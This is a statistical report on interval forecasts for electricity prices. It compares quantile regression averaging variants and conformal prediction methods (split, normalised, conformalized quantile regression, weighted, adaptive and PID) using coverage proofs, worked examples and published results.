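The width now includes the term [γ(0.95) − γ(0.05)]·σ̂(t), so it can grow after a run of large errors even if the point forecasts stay the same. γ should be close to −1.645 at the 5% level, 0 at the median and +1.645 at the 95% level if the point forecast is unbiased, the volatility estimate is accurate and the standardised errors are normal. In that case, QRA reproduces the rescaled error distribution of the previous section.

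The regression has some advantages over rescaling by hand. If σ̂ is always 20% too low, γ(0.95) rises to about 2.06 to compensate. The two tails can also respond differently to volatility, which suits a market where volatility mostly produces upward spikes. The extra input could also be something other than past errors, such as forecast residual load or the absolute gap between A and B, which would let the interval widen when they disagree in either direction.

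But noise in the volatility estimate σ̂ tends to pull its coefficient γ towards zero, which leaves intervals too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. The forecaster must also estimate one more coefficient for each quantile, often from very few observations in the tails.

### Many weights, few tail observations

Only about 9 observations in a 182-day window should fall below the 5% line, and fewer than 3 in a 56-day window. A regression with three forecasts and a constant passes exactly through four observations, so with 56 days more points lie on the line than below it. The position of the line therefore depends heavily on a few days.

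This makes QRA's intervals too narrow on average. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved it for data in which the outcome really is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs plus independent noise. With n observations, and d/n small, the share of new outcomes at or below the estimated α-quantile is approximately

α − (α − 1/2)·d/n

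for α above one half. With ten observations per input, an estimated 90% quantile covers only about 86% of outcomes. The result does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution. The same happens in reverse for lower quantiles, so a 90% interval should lose about 0.9·d/n of its coverage in total and a 50% interval about 0.5·d/n. At the median, the bias disappears.

Bai and colleagues traced the problem to errors in the weights. An error in the constant can raise or lower coverage, but errors in the weights always lower it. For example, the true 95% quantile of a standard normal error is 1.645. If mistakes in the weights make the quantile forecast 0.5 too high on half of all days and 0.5 too low on the other half, coverage is 98.4% on the high days and 87.4% on the low days, for an average of 92.9%. The average falls below 95% because the tail gets thinner further out, so raising the quantile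 gains less coverage than lowering it by the same amount loses.

For three forecasts and eight weeks of data, as in Kath and Ziel's study, the formula gives a coverage of about 85% for 90% intervals. The study's intervals covered 80.9% of outcomes on Nord Pool, so overfitting of this kind accounts for roughly half of the shortfall from 90%. The rest could come from changing volatility or from the theory's idealised assumptions.

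Larger samples reduce the bias, but slowly when there are many inputs. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) reports visible bias with 15 or 30 inputs and 300 observations, and notes that over-coverage is possible but less common than under-coverage. One remedy is to estimate a more extreme quantile than the one required. Under Bai and colleagues' formula, a forecaster with five forecasts and 182 days of data would estimate the 96.3% quantile to aim for 95% coverage.

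Correlation between the forecasts makes the weights unstable. The forecasts all predict the same price, so they usually move together, and many sets of weights fit the past almost equally well. If A and B have nearly always agreed, 0.5·A + 0.5·B and 3·A − 2·B give nearly the same values over most of the sample. But on a day when A is 75 and B is 85, the first gives 80 and the second gives 55.

Bai and colleagues' result also holds for correlated inputs, so correlation alone does not worsen average coverage in their setting. Coverage can suffer if the forecasts start to disagree in ways they did not during calibration, which is most likely when the market changes. A forecast that nearly duplicates the others also adds as much to d as a useful one.

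### Crossing quantiles

Because QRA estimates each quantile separately, the estimates can cross, with a lower quantile coming out above a higher one. In the example where forecasts of 50 and 100 had standard deviations of 1 and 3, the interval width shrinks to zero at a forecast of 25. At a forecast of 20, the 5% quantile is 20.3 and the 95% quantile is 19.7, which is impossible. Crossing is also common between neighbouring percentiles, where the true gap is small and estimation error can easily exceed it.

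The usual repair is to sort the quantile forecasts for each hour, as *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2024) does with 99 percentiles. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss. For any outcome, swapping two crossed forecasts lowers the sum of their losses by the difference between their levels times the size of the crossing. Here that is 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.6. But the sorted interval is still only 0.66 wide, which is far too narrow if the true standard deviation is 1. Isotonic QRA, a newer variant, instead imposes order constraints during estimation.

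### Using fewer inputs

The simplest way to reduce overfitting is to average the point forecasts and use the average as the only input. Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron called this the quantile regression machine (QRM). Another version, QRF, fits a separate quantile regression to each forecast and averages the resulting probability distributions.

Uniejewski compared these on German and Spanish day-ahead prices over 2,377 days from mid-2017 to 2023. The five point forecasts came from one autoregressive model fitted to five different transformations of the price. The table also includes the smoothed versions discussed below. The outer percentiles are the five lowest and five highest.

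| Method | 90% interval coverage, Germany / Spain | Pinball loss, all 99 percentiles | Pinball loss, ten outer percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors added to average forecast | 87.0% / 86.9% | 5.856 / 3.716 | 1.794 / 1.178 |
| QRA | 84.1% / 84.0% | 5.869 / 3.727 | 1.845 / 1.214 |
| QRM | 85.5% / 85.9% | 5.805 / 3.700 | 1.744 / 1.166 |
| QRF | 86.2% / 86.7% | 5.785 / 3.681 | 1.722 / 1.139 |
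| Smoothed QRA | 86.7% / 87.0% | 5.844 / 3.713 | 1.801 / 1.192 |
| Smoothed QRM | 87.6% / 88.0% | 5.791 / 3.691 | 1.718 / 1.147 |
| Smoothed QRF | 88.1% / 88.6% | 5.782 / 3.679 | 1.705 / 1.124 |

Plain QRA did slightly worse than adding quantiles of past errors. Averaging the forecasts before the regression reduced QRA's overall pinball loss by about 1%, but its loss in the outer percentiles fell by 5.5% in Germany and 4.0% in Spain. Bai and colleagues' theory predicts that extra inputs make these outer percentiles less accurate. Their formula predicts that going from five inputs to one raises the coverage of a 90% interval by 2.0 percentage points. The actual increases were 1.4 and 1.9 points.

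The drawback of QRM is that its only input is the average forecast, so disagreement between the models no longer affects the interval width. This probably mattered little here, since five versions of one model tend to produce similar forecasts. It could matter more with forecasts from very different models.

Factor QRA is a related approach for larger sets of forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014) applied principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated series in a few uncorrelated factors, to forecasts of British half-hourly prices from 32 models. They kept only the first factor as an input to the quantile regressions. They compared factor QRA with QRA on five hand-picked forecasts, estimating the weights on 184 days and testing on all of 2012.

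| | QRA | Factor QRA |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 45.7% | 46.7% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Winkler score, 50% intervals | 13.72 | 14.04 |
| Winkler score, 90% intervals | 25.40 | 25.11 |

Factor QRA was 1.1% better for the 90% interval and 2.3% worse for the 50% interval. The changes in coverage are again close to the gains of 2.0 and 1.1 points that the theory predicts. The extra forecasts seem to contain useful information about the middle of the distribution, where estimating their weights adds little error. The first factor mostly represents the average level of the forecasts, so this version is nearly the same as QRM.

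LASSO regularisation uses the data to select the inputs. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, shrinking the weights and setting many to exactly zero. The forecaster can then start with a long list of forecasts and keep different ones for different quantiles. Uniejewski describes the resulting reduction in pinball loss as significant, but says the intervals are still too narrow.

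### Smoothing the loss

Pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero. Smoothing QRA rounds it off, using a method that Fernandes, Guerre and Horta published in 2021. The smoothed loss is the average pinball loss that would result from adding normal noise to each outcome. Uniejewski sets the standard deviation of that noise at

H = 1.06·σ/n^(1/5)

where σ measures the spread of the residuals. With 182 observations, H is about 0.37σ.

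Fitting quantiles to noisier outcomes gives wider intervals. If the errors are normal, noise of this size increases their standard deviation by about 7%, which would raise the coverage of a 90% interval to about 92%. In Uniejewski's results, smoothing raised coverage by 1.9 to 3.0 points, in line with this calculation. Smoothing also improved every version's pinball loss, but for QRF the overall gain was only about 0.05%, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% in the outer percentiles.

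Smoothing therefore works much like a safety margin. It widens the intervals by about the same proportion on calm and volatile days, whatever made them too narrow. If the original intervals already had the right coverage, smoothing would make them too wide.

### Making the width follow disagreement

The hybrid factor approach of Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski changes the width equation itself. They fitted one autoregressive model to calibration windows of every length from 56 to 728 days, which gave 673 forecasts for each hour. The main version then works as follows:

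1. For each hour, compute the mean μ(t) and standard deviation s(t) of the 673 forecasts.
2. Subtract μ(t) from every forecast and from the actual price, and divide by s(t).
3. Summarise the standardised forecasts in up to six factors.
4. Run a quantile regression of the standardised price on those factors.
5. Multiply the resulting quantile by s(t) and add μ(t).

The last step makes the width proportional to s(t), so the interval widens whenever the forecasts differ more, whichever of them are higher. Forecasts from short and long windows tend to differ after a recent change in the market, which would make s(t) a rough signal of volatility.

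The table shows how many of the 24 hours passed Christoffersen's joint test for 98% intervals:

| Method | German day-ahead | German intraday | Polish day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| QRM | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Factor QRA without standardisation | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Factor QRA with standardisation | 19 | 23 | 19 |

Standardisation accounts for most of the improvement. In Germany's day-ahead market, however, the standardised version still failed for all 24 hours at the narrower 50% and 80% intervals. The comparison used coverage and profits from a simulated battery-trading strategy rather than a proper score. No method was consistently the most profitable, and it remains unclear how much sharpness was lost in exchange for better coverage.

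## Conformal prediction: interval widths with a coverage guarantee

QRA does not guarantee that a 90% interval will cover 90% of outcomes, and with small calibration samples such an interval usually covers fewer. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, however poor the forecasting model, as long as the data meet one condition. It sets the interval's width from ranked past errors. Vovk and colleagues developed the method in machine learning and set it out in a 2005 book. The idea of building intervals from absolute errors is older, and Zaborowski and colleagues trace it to Williams and Goodman's 1971 paper.

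### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is split conformal prediction. For a stated coverage of 1 − α, it works as follows:

1. Divide the past data in two and fit the forecasting model on the first part.
2. Forecast each of the n outcomes in the second part, the calibration sample, and compute the score s(i) = |y(i) − ŷ(i)|.
3. Sort the scores and find c, the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
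4. For a new point forecast ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − c to ŷ + c.

Here the absolute error is the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a forecast missed. The corrections described below work by changing this score.

The calibration sample must not be used to fit the model, because intervals built from in-sample residuals can fall far short of their stated coverage, as Lei, G'Sell and colleagues warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). Full conformal prediction, the original method, avoids dividing the data but takes far more computing, because it refits the model with each candidate value of the new outcome included. It keeps the candidates whose errors do not rank too high.

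### Why the guarantee holds

The condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. The interval covers the new outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than c, which happens exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower.
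3. The probability of that is k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), coverage is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution. A bad model has large errors, which make the intervals wide enough to maintain coverage.

Suppose the calibration sample has nine absolute errors: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20. For a 90% interval, k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so c is the largest error, 20. With a point forecast of 80, the interval runs from 60 to 100. The outcome falls outside it only if the new absolute error is the largest of the ten, which has a probability of one in ten. For an 80% interval, k is 8, c is 14 and the interval runs from 66 to 94.

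Nine scores is also the minimum for a finite 90% interval. With eight scores, k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth score, so the interval has to be infinite. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) gives the general condition that (n + 1)α must be at least 1, so a 99% interval needs at least 99 scores.

The guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as new outcomes, so coverage with one particular sample may be lower. If the nine scores are independent, there is a 13% chance that the largest is too small to give 80% coverage. With 999 scores, coverage is between 88% and 92% for about 95% of calibration samples.

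### Volatility and exchangeability

Changes in volatility do not by themselves violate exchangeability. In the two-regime example, where errors have a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on the volatile fifth of days, the scores are exchangeable if each day's regime is a fresh random draw. The guarantee then holds, but only for marginal coverage, which is the average over all days. With a large calibration sample, c is about 2.37, the same half-width as for a pooled error distribution, so the interval is again much too narrow on volatile days.

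The guarantee fails if volatile days come in long runs, because the order of the scores then carries information. After a long calm spell, all the calibration scores come from calm days and c is about 1.64. On the first volatile day, the interval has only a 42% chance of covering the outcome. The next section covers conformal methods that update the interval as new outcomes arrive.

The proof assumes that all the scores come from one model, so forecasters also depart from it when they refit the model every day. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024), for example, uses overlapping rolling windows. Each error is out-of-sample for the model that produced it, but the scores come from many models. This may matter little if successive models are similar.

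### The same idea as historical simulation

Where historical simulation uses a separate quantile of signed errors for each bound, split conformal prediction adds and subtracts one quantile of absolute errors, with a small correction to the rank. Zaborowski and colleagues use the same software routine for both methods and switch between them with a single setting. With 90 past errors, the 80% intervals compare as follows:

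| Method | Interval around the point forecast | Coverage if errors are exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | From the 10th to the 82nd smallest signed error | 79.1% |
| Historical simulation with corrected ranks | From the 9th to the 82nd smallest signed error | 80.2% |
| Split conformal prediction | Plus or minus the 73rd smallest absolute error | 80.2% |

Historical simulation has the same guarantee if its bounds are moved one rank outwards. The more important difference is that conformal intervals are centred on the point forecast, so they do not correct bias. Suppose the outcome exceeds the forecast by 1 on average, and errors have a standard deviation of 1 around that average. With a large sample, signed errors give an 80% interval that is 2.56 wide and shifted up by 1. Absolute errors give an interval 3.70 wide, and nearly all the outcomes outside it are above the upper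 bound.

Absolute errors give more precise estimates of the interval's bounds when the errors are symmetric around zero, because both tails then help to estimate the same number. With 50 standard normal errors, the upper bound of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 0.21 when estimated from absolute errors, compared with 0.30 from signed errors.

### Reading quantiles off a symmetric interval

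A forecaster who needs quantiles can treat the two ends of a conformal interval as quantile forecasts. If C(p) is the p-quantile of the absolute errors, Uniejewski and Ziel use

q̂(τ) = ŷ + C(2τ − 1) for τ above one half, and q̂(τ) = ŷ − C(1 − 2τ) for τ below it.

The upper end of the 90% interval is taken as the 95% quantile. This is correct only if half of the misses fall above the interval and half below, which the conformal guarantee does not ensure. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) points out that the interval is valid for any error distribution, but that the split of misses between the tails is arbitrary.

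Suppose the forecast is 80 and the price equals 70 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 10. The forecast is unbiased, but all its large errors are underestimates, as in a market with price spikes.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Misses below | Misses above | Expected Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal 90% interval | 67.0 | 93.0 | 0% | 10% | 46.1 |
| Correct 5% and 95% quantiles | 70.5 | 100.0 | 5% | 5% | 39.7 |

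The lower bound is below the lowest possible price, and the price exceeds the upper bound twice as often as it should for a 95% quantile forecast. The interval has the right coverage and is 12% narrower than the interval between the correct quantiles, but its Winkler score is 16% worse. When errors are skewed, historical simulation is the better choice because it estimates each tail from the errors on that side.

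### Normalised conformal prediction

The basic interval has the same width, 2c, every day. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (Simm, Hoose and Beucler, 2026) states that the method implicitly assumes a constant spread of errors. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, but good conditional coverage requires it.

Normalised conformal prediction divides each error by a prediction of its size:

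s(i) = |y(i) − ŷ(i)| / σ̂(i)

The forecaster finds c from these scores as before, and the interval becomes

ŷ − c·σ̂ to ŷ + c·σ̂

where σ̂ is the predicted error size for the new period. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains the logic: if two forecasts miss by the same amount, the miss is stranger where the forecaster expected more accuracy, so it should get a higher score.

This is Hull and White's rescaled error distribution, but with absolute errors and a corrected rank. In machine learning, however, σ̂ usually comes from the predictors rather than from recent errors. One approach fits a second model to the absolute errors. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) instead uses the distance to the most similar past cases, assuming that errors are larger in unfamiliar conditions. An electricity forecaster could predict σ̂ from residual load. A later section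 gives the results of Kath and Ziel, who tested normalisation on electricity prices.

The coverage guarantee survives however bad σ̂ is, provided the forecaster fits it without the calibration sample and the data are exchangeable. If σ̂ is always half the true error size, c doubles and the intervals are unchanged. An estimate that is wrong by different amounts on different days does more harm. This table shows the effect in the two-regime example, for 90% intervals and a large calibration sample:

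| Predicted error size | Half-width, calm / volatile | Coverage, calm / volatile |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant width) | 2.37 / 2.37 | 98% / 57% |
| Correct (1 or 3) | 1.64 / 4.93 | 90% / 90% |
| Correct plus 1 (2 or 4) | 1.82 / 3.64 | 93% / 78% |
| 3 on a random fifth of days, otherwise 1 | 2.97 / 2.97 on average | 97% / 61% |

In the last row, σ̂ has the right distribution but is unrelated to the regime. Marginal coverage is still 90%, but the intervals are 25% wider on average than without normalisation. Lei and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When the true spread was constant, normalisation widened the intervals, presumably because estimating σ̂ added noise.

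A predicted error size close to zero can make intervals too wide or too narrow. If σ̂ is 0.01 on a calibration day and the error is 1, the score is 100. In a sample of nine, that one score would set c and make nearly every later interval far too wide. In a large sample, it would hardly change c, but a new day with σ̂ of 0.01 would then get an interval of almost no width.

The usual remedy is to add a constant γ to σ̂ before dividing. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, report that γ = 1 worked considerably better than γ = 0 in their tests. But as the third row of the table shows, adding 1 to a correct σ̂ makes the intervals too wide on calm days and too narrow on volatile ones. As γ grows, the method approaches the constant-width version. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, warn that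 the bias is strongest where the true variance is small compared with the constant.

Romano and colleagues also point out that errors from the training data are too small to be a good basis for fitting σ̂. A neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves residuals that contain little information about where future errors will be large. A larger c compensates on average, but the widths still adapt poorly. A forecaster with enough data can avoid this by fitting σ̂ to a separate set of out-of-sample errors.

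### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from two estimated quantiles instead of a point forecast. Romano and colleagues proposed it as a way to combine the varying width of quantile regression with the conformal guarantee. For a 90% interval, the forecaster fits the 5% and 95% quantiles on the training data and computes a score for each calibration outcome:

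s(i) = max( q̂₀.₀₅(i) − y(i), y(i) − q̂₀.₉₅(i) )

The score is the distance to the nearer bound, with a positive sign if the outcome is outside the interval and a negative sign if it is inside. With quantiles of 68 and 98, a price of 104 scores 6 and a price of 90 scores −8. If c is the k-th smallest score, with k as before, the corrected interval runs from

q̂₀.₀₅ − c to q̂₀.₉₅ + c

Every interval widens if c is positive and narrows if c is negative. The two quantiles can come from any method, including QRA, so CQR can directly correct QRA's tendency to cover too few outcomes.

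With a single correction, the misses can still fall mostly in one tail, so Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each bound separately. The forecaster ranks q̂₀.₀₅ − y and y − q̂₀.₉₅ separately and takes the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉-th smallest value of each. Each bound is then guaranteed to be missed at most 5% of the time, so it can be used as a quantile forecast. This version needs at least 19 calibration scores instead of 9.

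They compared the methods on 11 standard regression datasets, with 90% intervals throughout:

| Method | Average width, random forests | Average width, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Normalised | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| CQR, one correction | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| CQR, one correction per bound | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Estimated quantiles without correction | 2.23 | 1.49 |

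All the conformal methods covered between 89.9% and 91.0% of outcomes, while the uncorrected quantiles covered 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks. Separate corrections made the CQR intervals 11% to 13% wider. The experiments divided each dataset at random, so these results show how CQR can perform when exchangeability holds. But a time series forecaster has to calibrate on past data and test on later data.

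Simm and colleagues came closer to testing that situation. They built models of six processes in clouds, such as rain formation and melting, calibrated them on simulated weather from 2022 and tested them on 2023. Split conformal prediction and CQR both covered roughly 90% of outcomes, and CQR's coverage was more consistent across small and large values. For rain evaporation, CQR brought a random forest's coverage down from 97.9% to 90.1%. But for the formation of raindrops from cloud droplets, it lowered coverage from 89.5% to 86.4%. The calibration sample had 1.6 million points, but they came from only six simulated days, so the sample may not have represented the following year well.

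CQR's main weakness under changing volatility is that it widens or narrows every interval by the same amount. Suppose that in the two-regime example the estimated quantiles give intervals half as wide as they should be in both regimes, at ±0.82 on calm days and ±2.47 on volatile ones. CQR then moves each endpoint outward by about 1.03, which brings overall coverage to 90%. But coverage is 94% on calm days and 76% on volatile days, because calm days needed a smaller correction and volatile days a larger one.

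Agrawal and O'Sullivan applied a separate correction to each bound of a neural network's intervals for British electricity prices. This restored marginal coverage, but coverage in hours with prices above 200 pounds rose only from 12% to 19%. The corrections were the same for every hour of the day and did not depend on whether a spike was likely.

An alternative method divides the CQR score by the width of the estimated interval, which makes the correction proportional to that width. In the example above, this would double every interval and restore 90% coverage on both kinds of day. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested this method and a similar one that divides by the distance from the estimated median to the relevant bound. Plain CQR gave the narrowest intervals on all 12 of their datasets. The median-based method sometimes gave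 extremely wide intervals because an estimated bound can lie very close to the estimated median, the same near-zero problem that affects normalised conformal prediction. Dividing by the full width reduces this risk because the full width is larger.

### What no method can guarantee

No method can guarantee conditional coverage in a useful form, desirable as that would be, without assumptions about the data. If the predictors are continuous, a method that did so would have to produce intervals of infinite expected width. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates earlier proofs of this result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

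This is because the calibration sample contains no other day with exactly tomorrow's forecast demand, wind and fuel prices. Without an assumption that similar days have similar errors, the data cannot rule out enormous errors under those conditions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the conditional mean and median.

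Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of all days. A crude way to achieve this is to use a 99% interval. It misses on 1% of days, so even if all the misses fell in one such group, the group's miss rate would be at most 10%. With normal errors of constant spread, the 99% interval is 57% wider than the 90% interval. They proved that no method with this guarantee can give substantially narrower intervals than the crude solution.

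Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within each of a limited number of groups chosen in advance. The forecaster divides the calibration sample into these groups and runs the method separately in each, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. If the forecaster knows each morning whether the day will be calm or volatile, the 73 volatile days in a year are enough for a 90% interval with coverage of 90.5% on volatile days. The method requires exchangeability within each group. The forecaster must also be able to identify the group beforehand, so a group could be "hours with high forecast residual load" but not "hours when the price exceeds 200 pounds".

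### When normalisation gives conditional coverage

With stronger assumptions, normalised conformal prediction can have the right coverage in calm and volatile periods without separate groups. Dewolf and colleagues show that it does so if the scores have the same distribution under all conditions and the observations are independent. The main case is the model from the start of the report,

y = μ + σ·z

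where μ and σ may depend on the conditions and z comes from one fixed distribution. If the point forecast equals μ and σ̂ = λσ for some constant λ, the score is |z|/λ. Neither μ nor σ appears in it, so the same c is right every day. A constant λ other than 1 does no harm, and neither does a bias in the point forecast that is always the same multiple of σ. The distribution of z can even be skewed, although the misses will then divide unequally between the tails.

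Dewolf and colleagues checked this with simulated data whose noise rose in proportion to the mean. They sorted the test cases into three equal groups by variance, first using the true variance and then a deliberately wrong estimate.

| 90% intervals | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width, grouped by true variance | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Normalised by the true σ, grouped by true variance | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
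| Constant width, grouped by wrong estimate | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Normalised by wrong estimate, grouped by wrong estimate | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

The constant-width intervals in the third row come from the same method as those in the first. Their coverage looks perfect only because the wrong estimate mixed calm and noisy cases in each group. A forecaster who checks coverage on days "expected to be volatile" therefore learns little if those expectations are poor.

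The assumption fails if the shape of the errors changes along with their size. In an electricity market, errors might be roughly symmetric when supply is ample and strongly skewed upwards when it is tight. No single c would then be right for both conditions, even with a perfect σ̂. Dewolf and colleagues found the same failure in simulated data that mixed two kinds of outcome. On six real datasets, only the methods that calibrated each group separately had consistently good coverage across groups.

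CQR estimates each bound directly, so the shape of the error distribution does not have to stay fixed. Sesia and Candès prove that its intervals approach the correct conditional quantiles as the sample grows, if the observations are independent and the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles. When the estimates come from QRA, this convergence requires the true quantiles to be linear in the point forecasts. If volatility changes while the forecasts do not, more data will not correct the estimates, and the conformal correction will restore only marginal coverage.

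## Conformal methods that adjust as volatility changes

The guarantee of split conformal prediction relies on a new error being equally likely to take any rank among past ones. When volatility clusters, the errors are not exchangeable because their ranks are partly predictable. The next error will probably rank higher after a volatile week than after a calm month.

The effect on coverage depends on the calibration sample. If the sample spans many calm and volatile spells in their usual proportions, marginal coverage stays close to the target, although the misses cluster in the volatile spells. If volatility rises to a level the sample hardly contains, marginal coverage also falls below the target. In the two-regime example, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, coverage then drops to 42%.

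Conformal methods proposed for changing volatility adjust the weight of each past error, the quantile level used on those errors, the interval width directly, or the model of the errors.

### Giving recent errors more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, replace the ordinary quantile of past scores with a weighted one:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a weight w(i) between 0 and 1 for each of the n calibration scores. The new score, still unknown, has a weight of 1.
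2. Divide every weight by the total, 1 + Σw(i).
3. Let c be the smallest value for which the scores at or below c carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

Setting every weight to 1 gives split conformal prediction. For data that drift, the paper suggests weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past.

With a long history, the new score then has a share of 1 − ρ of the total weight. Its value is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, and the whole interval becomes infinite if 1 − ρ exceeds α. A finite interval therefore requires ρ above 0.9 for 90% coverage and above 0.99 for 99% coverage. At ρ = 0.99, a score's weight takes 69 days to halve, so the method cannot adapt quickly in the far tails.

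Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ w(i)·d(i) / (1 + Σ w(i))

where d(i) measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if the i-th score and the new one trade places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every d(i) is zero and, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out, the weights do not hurt coverage. The bound also applies to equal weights, so it limits how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose.

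Suppose volatility jumps from 1 to 3 after a long calm spell, and 25 days have passed. Ignoring sampling noise, 90% intervals then perform as follows:

| Weights | Half-width | Actual coverage | Minimum coverage from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, very long history | 1.64 | 42% | 17% |
| ρ = 0.99 | 2.63 | 62% | 33% |
| ρ = 0.97 | 4.48 | 86% | 57% |

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible change in distribution. With ρ at 0.97, actual coverage is 86%, the same as when errors are rescaled by an exponentially weighted volatility estimate. But the threshold is then about as noisy as one from 66 equally weighted scores, whereas rescaling can still use years of errors to estimate the tails.

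On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. However, the forecaster has to guess the right ρ in advance, and after a long calm spell, errors from the last volatile spell will have little weight.

### Moving the target level

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) leaves the weights alone and changes the level. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level α(t), which the forecaster updates after each outcome:

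α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. The next interval uses the 1 − α(t+1) quantile of the scores.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. Ten misses in a row lower it from 0.10 to 0.01, so the forecaster uses the 99% quantile of past scores instead of the 90% quantile. If those scores all come from calm days, the half-width rises from 1.64 to 2.58 and coverage on volatile days rises from 42% to 61%. From there, 90 hits in a row would return the level to 0.10, while two more misses would lower it to −0.008. The interval is infinite whenever the level is at or below zero, so the next nine intervals would be infinite.

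Those infinite intervals are what make the guarantee work. An infinite interval cannot miss, so the working level never falls below −γ, and by the same reasoning it never rises above 1 + γ. After T periods it equals α(1) plus γ times the sum of all the (α − miss) terms. Since the level stays within limits, that sum does too, and dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

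This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the whole series. The guarantee also tightens slowly. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, it allows a miss rate between 0.9% and 19.1% after 1,000 days. The bound takes 9,100 days, or about 25 years, to come within one percentage point of the target. Actual miss rates usually settle much sooner.

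A small change to the method in software can break the guarantee. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited 13 packages and found that two, MAPIE and TorchCP, restrict the working level to between 0 and 1. A miss near the boundary then lowers the level by less than a full step, and the next interval can miss again. With a target miss rate of 10%, MAPIE's version missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes on three drifting series, above the theorem's limit of 10.6%. It missed 10.1% on independent data, so ordinary tests using such data would not reveal the fault.

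A large step size γ makes ACI react quickly but also makes the interval widths swing, while a very small one leaves it close to ordinary conformal prediction. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. AgACI, which Zaffran and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids choosing a single γ by running ACI with several step sizes and combining the resulting intervals using weights based on past performance.

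Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the squared daily returns of 12 stocks. They forecast each squared return with a GARCH model fitted to the last 1,250 trading days, and divided each error by that forecast. Even with this rescaling, coverage with the level fixed at 10% was clearly off target for four stocks, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500-day windows, so a few bad weeks at the start of a crisis would barely change the result.

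### Adjusting the width by feedback

ACI can only choose among past scores, so its widest finite interval is the largest error in the calibration sample. Conformal PID, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, removes that limit by adjusting the half-width itself. The name comes from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use in thermostats and similar devices. The half-width is the sum of three parts:

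- **Proportional.** After each outcome this part changes by η·(miss − α), where η is a step size, usually scaled to the recent range of scores. Used alone, it is known as quantile tracking.
- **Integral.** This part grows with the excess of misses over the expected number since the start, and turns negative if there have been too few.
- **Derivative.** A separate model, called a scorecaster, forecasts the next score from patterns in earlier ones.

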